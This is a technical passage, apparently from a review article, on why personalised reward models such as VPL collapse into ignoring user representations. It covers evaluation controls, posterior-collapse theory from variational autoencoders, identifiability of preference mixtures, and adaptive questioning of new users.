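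Researchers must also swap the histories after training. If they permanently assign each user someone else's history before training, the model can learn the new pairing, because the history still identifies the user. This may have happened when Romanova and colleagues trained their news model on the histories of similar users. It reached 78.9%, close to the 79.4% reached by the model trained on the right histories. But the model may instead have learned from the content of the substitute histories, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

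A test of a reward model therefore needs three accuracies: the model's accuracy with the user's own vector, its accuracy with another user's vector, and the accuracy of a single reward model trained without vectors. Kim and Kim report the first and the last. On the two-type data with the larger language model, the utility gap between them was 0.07 points, so the vectors had almost no practical value. Without the accuracy with another user's vector, one cannot tell whether the decoder ignored the vectors or used them without benefit.

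### Matching a representation to its owner

One can also test directly whether the model recovers each user's taste. Eldagla and colleagues did this with artificial users, for whom they knew the true reward. In their model, a direction in the embedding space represents each user's taste. They counted a match if a user's estimated direction was closer to that user's true direction than to anyone else's:

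match rate = share of users u for whom cos(estimate_u, truth_u) > cos(estimate_u, truth_w) for every other user w.

With N users, guessing gives a match rate of 1/N. Eldagla and colleagues' method did much better than that but still matched about half of the users to someone else. The same method had greatly improved predictions on artificial users. Both results are possible because mistaking a user for someone with similar tastes does little harm to predictions. The match rate is therefore a demanding test, and a low rate need not mean that the model has collapsed.

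Nobody knows the true rewards of real users, so a researcher could instead split each user's comparisons in half, compute a representation from each half and check whether the two representations match. This test would need some control for topic, because they could match only because the user keeps asking about the same subjects.

Matching the scores that the representations produce is also safer than matching the vectors. Eldagla and colleagues point out that, in models that build each user's reward from shared reward functions, one can mix those functions and adjust the users' weights without changing any scores. The individual weights therefore have no fixed meaning. Matching scores would also reveal a decoder that ignores differences between the vectors, because all users would then have the same scores.

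### Measuring accuracy on disputed pairs

Pairs on which everyone agrees can hide a collapse. Let q be the share of disputed pairs, a the accuracy on agreed pairs and d the accuracy on disputed pairs. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) · a + q · d.

Suppose that two equally large groups of users disagree on 20% of the pairs, and that a model is right on 75% of the pairs they agree on. If the model ignores the user, it gets 50% of the disputed pairs right, and its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. If it separates the groups perfectly and predicts disputed pairs as well as agreed ones, its accuracy is 25 points higher on the disputed pairs but only 5 points higher overall, at 75%.

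Testing on only the disputed pairs is still more sensitive, despite the smaller sample. On all 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.4 points, so the 5-point gap is three to four times the standard error. On the 200 disputed pairs, the standard error rises to 3.5 points, but the gap grows to 25 points, which is seven times the standard error. The gap was also larger on disputed pairs in Poddar and colleagues' Pets data, where VPL beat a single reward model by 5 points on all pairs and by 37 on disputed pairs.

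Without this breakdown, Kim and Kim's figures for the two-type data fit very different situations. A single reward would score about 62% if half of the pairs were disputed and it predicted 75% of the agreed pairs correctly. Perfect separation of the types could then add 12.5 points, and VPL's failure to gain anything would be serious. But it would also score about 62% if only 5% of the pairs were disputed and it predicted 63% of the agreed pairs correctly, and perfect separation could then add only 0.65 points.

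The 50% baseline holds only for groups of equal size. If 80% of users prefer one of two answers, a model that always predicts that answer is right 80% of the time. Computing accuracy separately for each group and then averaging the results brings the baseline back to 50%.

Disputed pairs are also harder to identify among real people, whose choices are partly random. Suppose two users have the same taste and each picks their preferred answer 75% of the time. They will choose differently on 37.5% of pairs by chance, and no model could predict more than 50% of their choices on those pairs. A researcher who selects every pair on which two people differed may therefore mistake noise for collapse. Asking the same users again and keeping only the pairs on which they still disagree would reduce this problem.

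### Checking that the test itself works

When user representations don't improve a model, the users may agree, or the method may be unable to find their differences. A positive control helps distinguish these cases by adding a known preference to the data. Eldagla and colleagues did this with PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. For each comparison, they took the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers and replaced its component along one direction with an artificial preference, which was positive for half of the users and negative for the other half.

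With 15 comparisons per user and no added preference, the model correctly predicted 54% of held-out choices. With an added preference half as large as a typical difference between two answers, it predicted 83%. A single direction for all users reached only 57% on the same data. So 15 comparisons per user were enough to detect a preference of that strength. The method could still have missed a weaker preference, or one that does not lie along a single direction.

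Adding preferences of several strengths to the data shows how weak a preference must be before detection begins to fail. Zheng and colleagues gave each user in their video data a randomly chosen favourite type of feature and amplified its effect by one of four amounts. They then tried to identify the favourite from the learned weights, and scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the score rose from 0.57 for the weakest preference to 0.89 for the strongest. A test this sensitive can rule out strong preferences with some confidence, but not preferences weaker than the weakest they added.

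A negative control removes the preference from the data. Eldagla and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the comparisons and retrained the model. Accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, as expected when there is no preference to learn. Accuracy clearly above 50% would have meant that the model was using some other clue to pick the answer.

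Such clues can inflate accuracy and make user representations appear to collapse. Eldagla and colleagues found one in the public code for LoRe, a method that gives each user a set of weights on shared reward functions. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, which left brackets and quotation marks around it. The model could pick the chosen answer by the absence of these marks, and its accuracy was about 98%. All the shared reward functions had converged on this clue, so users' weights could not distinguish them. After the correction, accuracy fell to about 59% and the reward functions no longer converged.

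Random labels reveal an error like this only if the researcher randomizes them before formatting the answers. The brackets then still mark whichever answer the code treats as rejected, so accuracy stays suspiciously high. If the researcher randomizes the labels after formatting, the brackets no longer predict the label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the error goes unnoticed.

The split between training and test data can also leak information. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts, together with every answer to them, because many comparisons in their artificial dataset share the same prompts and answers. If they had split the data by individual comparison, a model could have memorised which answers tend to win and then been tested on those same answers. To test whether a model works for new users, a researcher has to hold out whole users as well.

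These tests give averages, which can hide that a model has collapsed for some users but not for others. Checking each user separately takes a lot of data. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, a tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect of swapping histories. This is weak evidence that personalisation mattered to only a few people, because each user had only about five test items, so a single item could change a user's accuracy by 20 points. When the researchers simulated users who all had the same expected effect, the results were almost as concentrated. Pooling users with similar tastes gives more reliable figures, and Zhao and colleagues did this to show that VPL failed users with rare preferences.

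## Why does training lead a reward model to ignore the user?

Researchers knew about posterior collapse long before anyone built reward models for individual users. VPL takes its encoder, decoder and KL term from the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses a sentence or an image into a vector z and reconstructs the original from z. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) trained a VAE on sentences and found that, without special measures, the encoder's output ended up equal to the prior in nearly every run. Researchers have since blamed the KL term, decoders that can work without z, the way the encoder and decoder learn together, and the form of the model. Any of these could apply to reward models, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

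### What it costs to encode a user

The KL term is an obvious possible cause of collapse because it is lowest when every user has the same representation. It would cause collapse by itself only if giving users different representations increased the KL term by more than it reduced the rest of the loss.

Suppose that two equally common types of user disagree on a share d of all pairs. On these pairs, a model without information about the user's type can do no better than predict 50%, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With that information, the model can bring the loss close to zero. The user's type makes no difference on the other pairs, so information about it lowers the average loss per comparison by at most d · ln 2.

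The size of the KL penalty follows from a standard identity, which *On the Mechanisms of Collaborative Learning in VAE Recommenders* (Vuong, Monteil and colleagues, 2026) applies to film and music recommenders. The average KL term equals the information that z carries about the user's history, plus the mismatch between the prior and the distribution of z over all users. Telling two equally common types apart takes one bit, which is ln 2 in the units of the loss. The penalty for encoding the type is therefore at least β · ln 2, and the type can be worth encoding whenever d is larger than β.

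At d = 0.2 and β = 3×10⁻⁶, the middle of the three values that Kim and Kim tried, the gain is 0.14 and the minimum KL penalty is 0.000002. A real encoder will have a larger penalty than the minimum, but it can still be much smaller than the gain. If the encoder gave every one of 1,024 dimensions a mean of +1 for one type and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, the KL term would be 512. Multiplied by β, that gives a penalty of 0.0015, about a ninetieth of the gain.

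The gain of 0.14 assumes that the history reveals the type and that users choose without noise. Kim and Kim's proposed remedy gives a more cautious estimate. With the smaller language model, it raised accuracy on the four-type data from about 57% to 61.6%, which would lower the loss by about 0.017 if each model were equally confident on every pair. The penalty for identifying one of four types is at least 0.000004 at the same β, so even this smaller gain is about 4,000 times the minimum penalty.

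The effective penalty was probably even smaller. Kim and Kim list a schedule that varies the KL weight between zero and its full value over a cycle of 10,000 steps. Their batch size and number of epochs imply only about 3,500 steps on the four-type data. If the schedule starts at zero and counts one step per batch, the weight never reached its full value.

The pattern across settings doesn't fit this explanation either. If the penalty were causing the collapse, a higher β should make it worse, but on the two-type data VPL had no active units at the smallest β and about 90% active at a β ten times larger. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a very small β barely constrains the scale of z, so the encoder could separate the types by differences too small to count as active. Even if it did, the decoder didn't use those differences, since accuracy was no higher than for a single reward.

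### Can the decoder do without the user?

The decoder in Bowman and colleagues' model predicts each word of a sentence from z and the preceding words. It can model sentences well without z. To test whether this was why the decoder made no use of z, the researchers hid the preceding words from it.

When the decoder could see the words, the VAE had a test loss of 101, including a KL term of 2, while a language model without z had a loss of 100. When the words were hidden, the VAE's loss was 125, including a KL term of 15, while the model without z had a loss of 135. So z carried much more information and was much more useful when the decoder couldn't see the words.

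Kim and Kim give a similar explanation for VPL. They argue that the complete prompt and answer contain enough information for the decoder to predict the choice without z. They also suggest that noisy feedback and complex texts make the encoder's output unstable during training, which leads the decoder to ignore it.

The comparison with text models is imperfect, because the earlier words of a sentence help to predict the next one, but the text of two answers can't show which of two opposed users is choosing between them. The text also explained very little of users' choices in Kim and Kim's experiments. A single reward with 57% accuracy has a loss of about 0.683 if equally confident on every pair, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Some of the remaining error was noise, but their remedy shows that a better user representation could reduce the error.

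Collapse can happen even without a powerful decoder. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, showed that it can occur when the encoder and decoder are both linear. They also proved that, in this linear case, training with the KL term adds no local optima beyond those present when maximising the probability of the data directly.

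A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. When users agree on most pairs, the decoder can reduce its loss quickly by learning their shared preferences, and using z helps only on the few disputed pairs. This would fit VPL's success on the two-type data of Poddar and colleagues, where every pair was disputed, and its failure on Kim and Kim's version, which must have mixed in many agreed pairs. A few disputed pairs might not be enough to train the decoder to use z because of how the encoder and decoder learn from each other.

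### How the encoder and decoder can hold each other back

Consider a simplified reward model:

r(A, z) = a(A) + z · b(A).

Here a(A) is the part of the score that all users share, b(A) determines how much the score depends on the user, and z is a single number. For a pair of answers A and B, let Δa = a(A) − a(B) and Δb = b(A) − b(B). The predicted probability that the user chooses A is p = σ(Δa + z · Δb). Let y be 1 if the user chose A and 0 otherwise. A step of gradient descent on the prediction loss then pushes

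- Δb in proportion to (y − p) · z, and
- the encoder's mean μ in proportion to (y − p) · Δb.

If z contains no information about the user's choice and averages zero, the gradients on Δb from different users cancel out, so the decoder doesn't learn to use z. If Δb is zero, the gradient on μ is also zero, so the encoder doesn't learn to make z informative. Each network can improve only after the other has made some progress.

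How hard is it to leave this state? Suppose that the encoder gives the two types means of +m and −m with a standard deviation of 1, and that Δb equals b on disputed pairs and zero on the rest. For small m and b, the average loss differs from that of a collapsed model by about

−½ · d · m · b + ⅛ · d · b² + ½ · β · m².

The first term is the benefit of using z, the second is the harm from noise in z, and the last is the KL penalty. For a given m, the best b is 2m, which makes the total −½ · (d − β) · m².

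This gives the same threshold as the earlier calculation. If β is larger than d, any small move away from collapse increases the loss, so the model stays collapsed. If β is smaller than d, a small move in the right direction reduces the loss and the model can escape, but the reduction is tiny at first. With d = 0.2, means of ±0.1 lower the loss by only 0.001, compared with 0.14 for complete separation. Under plain gradient descent, the speed of escape is roughly proportional to d, so with a fifth as many disputed pairs it takes about five times as many steps, and training can end before the model has moved far from collapse.

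The start of training can make this worse. An untrained decoder has random weights, so b is not zero, and the noise in z adds random amounts to the scores on every pair. Making b smaller is the quickest way to reduce the loss. Bowman and colleagues describe much the same problem in their sentence model, where random variation in z led the decoder to ignore z early in training. After that, they write, "little to no gradient signal passes between" the encoder and decoder.

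Once b is close to zero, only the KL term still pushes the encoder in a consistent direction, towards the prior. With plain gradient descent and β = 3×10⁻⁶, this would barely move the encoder in a few thousand steps. But Poddar and colleagues used AdamW, as did Kim and Kim. This optimiser divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way can move a parameter about as fast as a large one, unless the random gradients from the prediction loss are much larger. This may be how a penalty that adds almost nothing to the loss can still erase the user representation.

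### Evidence that the path of training matters

If collapse depends on how training unfolds, the same objective should sometimes lead to collapse and sometimes not. Lucas and colleagues found this in VAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. The decoder in these models assumes a certain variance in the data, and a high value has much the same effect as a high β. About 90% of the dimensions of z collapsed when the variance was fixed at 10, and none did when it was fixed at 0.01. When the models instead learned the variance during training, those that started at 10 and those that started at 0.01 ended with similar values, 1.32 and 1.19, but 74% of the dimensions had collapsed in the first group and 23% in the second.

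*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* tests the idea more directly. The researchers trained a small VAE on artificial sequences and tracked 500 of them. At first, neither the encoder nor the decoder used the latent variable z. The decoder then began to depend on z, but the encoder's output stayed at the prior. Because the objective penalises disagreement between the two networks, the decoder gradually stopped using z.

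They then changed only the order of training. Before each decoder update, they updated the encoder until it stopped improving. They returned to ordinary training once z stopped gaining information. The table shows the results for text from Yahoo, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Active dimensions, out of 32 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, KL weight 1 | 0 | 329.0 |
| KL weight raised from 0.1 to 1 | 0 | 328.6 |
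| KL weight fixed at 0.4 | 8.0 | 328.7 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 20.4 | 332.2 |
| Extra encoder updates, KL weight 1 | 8.0 | 328.2 |

With the extra updates, the model used z at the full KL weight and fitted the test data best, so the KL penalty was not what kept the ordinary model from using z. Lowering the KL weight to 0.2 activated more dimensions but made the fit worse. Raising the weight gradually did not help, and Lucas and colleagues report that models typically collapse again once the weight returns to normal.

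The encoder in these VAEs receives the sentence that the decoder has to reproduce, whereas VPL's encoder receives only the user's other choices. Extra encoder updates can help VPL only if those choices reveal the user's type, which they may not do if there are too few of them.

VPL may also fail in a different order. Kim and Kim found that the encoder lost its early signal, while the decoder hardly used z at any point. We would expect this if the decoder never started to use z and the KL term then pulled the encoder back. However, the early signal may have reflected topics rather than users' tastes.

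VPL's lower accuracy on Pets with the larger language model also suggests that the path of training matters. Kim and Kim used the same β and the same kind of data with both models, so neither the KL penalty nor the share of disputed pairs can explain the difference. The larger model's embeddings may have made the user's type harder to learn, but Kim and Kim did not test this.

### When ignoring the user fits the data equally well

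So far, collapse has looked like a failure to find a better solution. Sometimes there is no better solution to find. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the posterior collapses if and only if z is non-identifiable, meaning that the probability of the data under the fitted model is the same for every value of z. The proof needs only Bayes' rule:

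p(z | data) ∝ p(z) · p(data | z).

The posterior over z equals the prior if and only if p(data | z) does not depend on z. This holds even for the exact posterior, so collapse doesn't require neural networks or an approximate training objective.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters and a flexible model in which z takes two values. The model can fit the data with each value of z producing one cluster, or with each value producing both clusters, in which case z makes no difference. Both solutions fit equally well, so training doesn't favor the first. When the data has only one cluster, both values of z describe that cluster and the posterior collapses again. Something similar would happen in a reward model whose users all had the same taste.

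The theorem describes a collapsed model but does not explain how training produces one. If each user supplies only one comparison, a collapsed reward model fits the data as well as one that separates users. For example, when half of the users choose A and half choose B, predicting 50% for everyone fits as well as modeling two opposed types. The types can be distinguished only when the same user makes several choices. If a user answers two disputed pairs, both in line with their type, the collapsed model gives that combination a probability of ¼, while a model with two types gives it ½.

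VPL's objective makes no use of this at β = 1, where it is a lower bound on the probability of a single choice, averaged over every z that a user might have. A model maximizes that probability by matching the share of users who chose each answer, which a collapsed model can already do. The user's history does not change this result, because the objective applies the full KL penalty to every comparison. If it applied the penalty once per user and spread it over n comparisons, the effective β would be 1/n. Encoding the user's type would then improve the objective once users had more than one disputed pair each on average.

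This explains why VPL needs a β well below 1 on language data, but it doesn't explain Kim and Kim's results. Their β values were so small that a model would have scored better on the objective by separating the users.

### Why a model mixes users at all

Some mixing of users is useful because a model can then apply what it learns from one user to another. Vuong and colleagues studied this in VAE recommenders, where the encoder reads a list of items a user has watched or played and the decoder predicts what else the user would choose. They proved that a training step on one user is sure to help another if the two users' representations are within a certain radius of each other. The radius is smaller when the users' data are less alike or when the decoder is very sensitive to z.

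Minimizing the KL term brings users' distributions closer together. Vuong and colleagues show that the average distance between two users' distributions is at most a constant times the square root of the average KL term. As the KL term approaches zero, the distributions therefore become the same. They warn that giving the term too large a weight β can cause collapse, although a moderate β helps users with related tastes learn from each other.

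The prediction loss instead pushes apart the representations of users with different data. When these representations overlap, the decoder has to compromise between the users, and the theory gives a formula for the resulting increase in loss. For two opposed users with identical representations, the increase is ln 2 per user for each disputed pair and zero for each pair on which they agree, which matches the gain calculation above.

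In a collapsed reward model, a training step on a user who chose A raises the relative score of A for everyone. This improves predictions for users who agree and worsens them for those who don't, so during training, accuracy can rise for one user while falling for another with opposite preferences. Across the whole population, the effects of these steps largely cancel out.

Vuong and colleagues' analysis also suggests why a reward model might give similar representations to users with opposite preferences. A smooth encoder produces similar representations for similar inputs. In a recommender, two users with similar inputs have chosen many of the same items, so they probably have similar tastes. In VPL, two users with opposite preferences who answered the same eight questions give the encoder the same sixteen answers, with only the chosen and rejected labels swapped. Two users who share a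 taste but answered different questions give it entirely different texts. Early in training, the encoder may therefore place opposed users close together and like-minded users far apart. This is an inference from the recommender theory, and neither paper tests it on reward models. It would fit the results on the two-type data, where the representations varied a lot but did not improve accuracy.

Sampling the histories at random may add to the problem. Recommenders often hide a random part of each user's history during training, and Vuong and colleagues proved that this can bring distant users together but also push similar users apart. VPL similarly pairs comparisons with randomly chosen histories, so the same user appears at different points in the vector space. This makes it harder for the decoder to learn what any one point means. Poddar and colleagues nevertheless needed several histories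 per comparison on larger datasets, so the benefit may outweigh this drawback.

### Experiments that could settle the question

VPL most likely collapses because its encoder and decoder fail to start learning together. A low share of disputed pairs slows their learning, and the KL term removes whatever signal the encoder had. However, the evidence comes mainly from VAEs, and the two main VPL studies can't settle the question because they differ in β, in the share of disputed pairs and in the language models.

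A first step would be to train the same language model on two datasets, one with only the disputed pairs from the two-type data and one with both disputed and agreed pairs, using β = 0 and β = 3×10⁻⁶ for each. If only the data mattered, VPL would fail on the mixed pairs even at β = 0. If VPL worked on the mixed pairs at β = 0 but collapsed at β = 3×10⁻⁶, the KL term would be responsible, even though it adds very little to the loss.

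That experiment would still not show whether the KL term makes collapse the better solution or only keeps training from reaching a better one. A researcher could test this by starting from a model that already separates the users. Because the types of simulated users are known, the researcher can first train the encoder to identify them, then train the decoder to use the encoder's output, and finally continue with VPL's ordinary objective and no type labels. If the encoder can't learn the types even with labels, the cause is the lack of information in the users' histories.

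The table shows what each explanation predicts on the mixed pairs, at a β where VPL normally collapses.

| Change to training | The KL cost exceeds the gain | The text makes z unnecessary | The networks fail to get started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a model that separates users | Collapse returns | Collapse returns | Users stay separate |
| Update the encoder more often than the decoder | Collapse | Collapse | Less collapse, if the encoder is the one lagging |
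| Train for much longer | Collapse | Collapse | Users may separate late |

Starting from a separated model is the most informative of these tests because it does not depend on which network learns more slowly. The researcher should also compare the training losses of the separated model and a collapsed one. If the separated model has a lower loss, including the KL term, and stays separated, the objective is sound and the researcher needs to change how training begins. If the separated model collapses as training continues, the objective has to change.

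## How many comparisons are needed to tell two users apart?

A reward model may treat all users alike because its training failed, or because the users' past comparisons don't contain enough information to tell them apart. If two users saw the same pairs and made the same choices, every encoder gives them the same representation, and better training cannot change this.

### The evidence in a short history

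Suppose that two equally common types of user disagree on 20% of pairs. Each user picks their type's preferred answer 90% of the time and picks the other by mistake 10% of the time. Suppose also that an ideal encoder has access to each type's preferred answer on every pair.

When both types prefer the same answer, the user's choice contains no information about their type. On a disputed pair, one type is nine times as likely as the other to make any given choice. Each such choice therefore adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence for the type it matches. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats.) Because 10% of choices point to the wrong type, the average evidence for the right one is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats per disputed pair. For n comparisons, a share d of disputed pairs and a slip rate e,

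expected evidence = n · d · (1 − 2e) · ln((1 − e)/e).

Eight comparisons give 8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × ln 9, or about 2.8 nats of evidence. If every user provided exactly that much evidence, the odds would be about 17 to 1 in favour of the right type.

But the amount varies a lot between users. The chance that a history contains no disputed pair is 0.8⁸, so 17% of users give no evidence of their type, and an encoder can only guess. For about 5.5% more, the choices on disputed pairs cancel out. Overall, the ideal encoder identifies the right type 85% of the time.

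The table repeats the calculation for other histories. The last column shows how much the ideal encoder could add to a single reward's overall accuracy if 20% of the test pairs were disputed. Knowing every user's type for certain would add 8 points.

| User's history | Expected evidence (nats) | Users with no disputed pair | Users identified correctly | Possible gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
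| 2 random pairs | 0.7 | 64% | 64% | 2.3 points |
| 4 random pairs | 1.4 | 41% | 74% | 3.8 points |
| 8 random pairs | 2.8 | 17% | 85% | 5.6 points |
| 16 random pairs | 5.6 | 3% | 94% | 7.0 points |
| 32 random pairs | 11.2 | 0.1% | 99% | 7.8 points |
| 1 disputed pair | 1.8 | 0% | 90% | 6.4 points |
| 3 disputed pairs | 5.3 | 0% | 97% | 7.6 points |

One pair on which the two types of user disagree is more useful for telling users apart than eight random pairs, and three such pairs are more useful than sixteen random ones. If the types disagreed on only 5% of pairs, 66% of users would have no such pair among eight random ones.

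If users choose wrongly 25% of the time instead of 10%, the evidence from a disputed pair falls from 1.76 to 0.55 nats, so telling two users apart takes about three times as many comparisons. At 50%, the evidence falls to zero, which is why VPL lost its advantage when Poddar and colleagues reversed half of the choices in the histories.

When all histories come from a small fixed pool, as in UltraFeedback-P, the chance of telling two users apart depends heavily on how many pairs in that pool are disputed. If 3 of 16 pairs are disputed, one in ten random histories of eight pairs contains none of them. If the pool has no disputed pairs, longer histories don't help.

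### Did VPL have too little information?

Kim and Kim attribute VPL's collapse partly to sparse preference data, but their results show that the histories did contain usable information. On the four-type data, where VPL collapsed, their method beat a single reward by about 4.5 points using the same histories of up to eight comparisons.

They also tested shorter histories of two, three or four comparisons, using the 3-billion-parameter language model.

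| Method | Accuracy with 2–4 comparisons | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 56.94% | – |
| VPL | 56.92% | 31% |
| Kim and Kim's remedy | 58.12% | 61% |

Shortening the histories raised VPL's active units from zero to 31%, whereas it should have made the collapse worse if sparse histories were the cause. VPL's accuracy stayed at that of a single reward. Kim and Kim write that VPL "mitigates collapse with fewer pairs" but captures preferences poorly.

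The extra activity may again reflect topics rather than taste. An average over three comparisons varies more with their topics than an average over eight, so some dimensions could cross the threshold for that reason alone.

Shorter histories reduced the remedy's gain over a single reward from about 4.5 points to 1.2. The ideal encoder in the earlier example would also lose part of its gain, but a smaller part. Sparse data therefore limit what a working encoder can achieve, but they don't explain why VPL gained nothing from eight comparisons.

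This is one experiment with one language model, and Kim and Kim don't report how much its results vary between runs. The experiment changed only the length of the histories, so a low share of disputed pairs could still slow training as described earlier.

Kim and Kim also suggest that noisy feedback contributes to collapse. But VPL collapsed on the four-type data without added noise, and flipping 25% of the pairs hardly changed its accuracy (56.98%, compared with 57.03%).

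### Learning which types exist

The ideal encoder was given each type's preferences in advance. A real model has to learn them from its training data, and some kinds of data don't contain enough information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) models a user's reward as a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as its relevance or style. Each user has a vector of weights w. The paper proves that the distribution of w across the population can't be recovered if each user supplies only one comparison, even with infinitely many users.

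A counterexample proves this. Half of the users have weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w. If users in one half choose A over B with probability p, those in the other half do so with probability 1 − p. The overall share choosing A is then 50% on every pair, as it would be if every user were undecided. Unequal groups can cause the same problem, since a population with 70% at w and 30% at −w produces the same data as one with 40% at w and 60% undecided. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a similar ambiguity, in which a split may reflect lasting differences between users, a forced choice that hides the lack of a clear preference, or both.

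Asking each user to pick a favourite from three answers distinguishes a population split between opposite preferences from an undecided one. Suppose one answer is detailed, the other two are equally concise, and users pick each answer with probability proportional to e^reward. Half of the users give the detailed answer a reward 3 higher than the others, and half give it a reward 3 lower. The first half pick it 91% of the time and the second half 2%, for an average of 47%. A population of undecided users would pick it 33% of the time. With only one detailed and one concise answer to choose from, both populations would pick the detailed one 50% of the time.

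For the general result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem from econometrics. Its proof starts where all the options are equally attractive and tracks how the choice probabilities change with the options' features. The slope gives the average weights in the population, the curvature gives the average squared weights, and higher derivatives give the remaining moments. Together, the moments determine the distribution of weights. With two options, the starting probability is 50%, where the logistic curve has no curvature, so the squared weights cancel out. They remain with three options because the starting probability is 33%, where the curve bends.

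The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Rewards are linear in known features, and users choose with the kind of randomness that the Bradley-Terry model describes.
- The moments of the weights don't grow too fast, which holds for most common distributions, including the normal.
- The features of the answers can take any value in some region around zero.
- The prompts and answers a user sees are independent of the user's taste.

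The last assumption is plausible when researchers assign prompts at random, but much less plausible in a real product, where people write their own prompts.

Chidambaram and colleagues state the negative result for any finite number of comparisons per user, but their proof covers only one comparison per user. Under the same assumptions, two comparisons from each user are enough, because users with firm tastes repeat their choices more often than undecided users. The probability of two matching choices depends on the squared weights, so the moment argument applies again.

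Even one comparison per user can be enough if the population is simple. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise data are enough to recover two Bradley-Terry types, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the condition as at least five items, with data on every pair. The exceptions include types that are exactly opposite. The helpfulness and honesty types in Poddar and colleagues' two-type data are nearly opposite, because Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two disagree. In their four-type data, different types can still agree on some pairs.

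VPL, however, uses several comparisons from each user, grouped by user, so the impossibility result doesn't explain its collapse. The result does matter for datasets that don't record who made each choice. For such data, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that one cannot learn even the average reward across users.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps, using three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice between short descriptions of behaviour. The researchers then sorted users into types and trained a language model for each type. With two options, the best of these models predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices for the two opposite personalities. With three options, it predicted 58.4% for both. Models trained with the true types reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so the third option produced only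 a minority of the possible gain. A choice among three answers can carry more information than a choice between two, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Learning from other users

Even when the tastes in a population are known, each new user must still be placed among them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a user's weights can be worked out from that user's comparisons alone if there are at least as many varied comparisons as features. If the features are the 4,096 numbers in an embedding from Llama-3.1-8B, the user would have to make at least 4,096 comparisons. The calculation also uses the probability of each choice, so the user would have to answer each question many times.

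An encoder can manage with far fewer only because users resemble one another. *Preference Completion* (2015) analyses a table of scores with one row per user and one column per item. If r underlying patterns generate the whole table, the number of comparisons needed from each user is about

r · (1 + number of items / number of users).

With 5 patterns, 1,000 items and 10,000 users, the formula gives 5.5 comparisons per user. The paper proves that roughly this many are necessary and that at most a logarithmic factor more are sufficient, though that factor can be large for a table of this size. Without information from other users, each user would need more comparisons than there are items. The result applies to a fixed list of items, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated before.

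### Choosing which questions to ask

One disputed pair can reveal more than eight random ones, so a developer can save users a lot of effort by choosing which pairs to ask about. Poddar and colleagues use VPL's encoder to choose them. After training, they draw many candidate sets of two to eight comparisons from the data. For each set, they run the encoder on every possible combination of answers, from 4 combinations for two comparisons to 256 for eight. They then calculate how much information the answers would give about z, and keep the most informative set. In the two-type example, a disputed pair removes about half of the one bit of uncertainty about the user's type, and a pair on which everyone agrees removes none.

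In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues got the same performance from chosen questions as from twice as many random ones. They also describe about two chosen questions as comparable to about eight random ones, which is close to the estimate from the two-type calculation. They did not test this way of choosing questions on language models.

Choosing questions carefully can improve a model that already distinguishes users, but it can't repair one whose encoder has collapsed. A collapsed encoder produces the same output for every combination of answers, so every set of questions appears equally uninformative.

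Poddar and colleagues choose the questions once and give every new user the same set. With more than two types of user, letting each question depend on the previous answers can help. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Each simulated user cares about two to four of the many possible features of a response, such as humour or formal definitions. The system may ask about five features before a language model writes the response.

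Bose and colleagues tested several systems, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to ask users questions. The model was rewarded for how well the final response fitted the user. On one medical task, it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. Bose and colleagues write that none of these matched any user's preferences, but their table lists error prevention for one of the eight.

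Asking every user the same first question is reasonable because the system knows nothing about them yet, but the later questions also hardly depended on users' answers. When two users answered the same question differently, the questioner changed its next question in 0% to 28% of cases, depending on the dataset. It had settled on a sequence that worked acceptably for the average user. Bose and colleagues attribute the lack of adaptation to the single reward at the end of the conversation, which doesn't show which questions were useful.

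Their alternative first learns how preferences go together, for example that people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the user and chooses the next question accordingly, and it changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases. The table shows how well the final responses matched users' preferences, on a scale where 0% is a response written with no information about them and 100% is one written with complete information.

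| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Questioner trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| Learned correlations, adaptive questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

On three of the four datasets, the trained questioner did worse than assuming average preferences. The better method beat that baseline by only 4 to 6 points.

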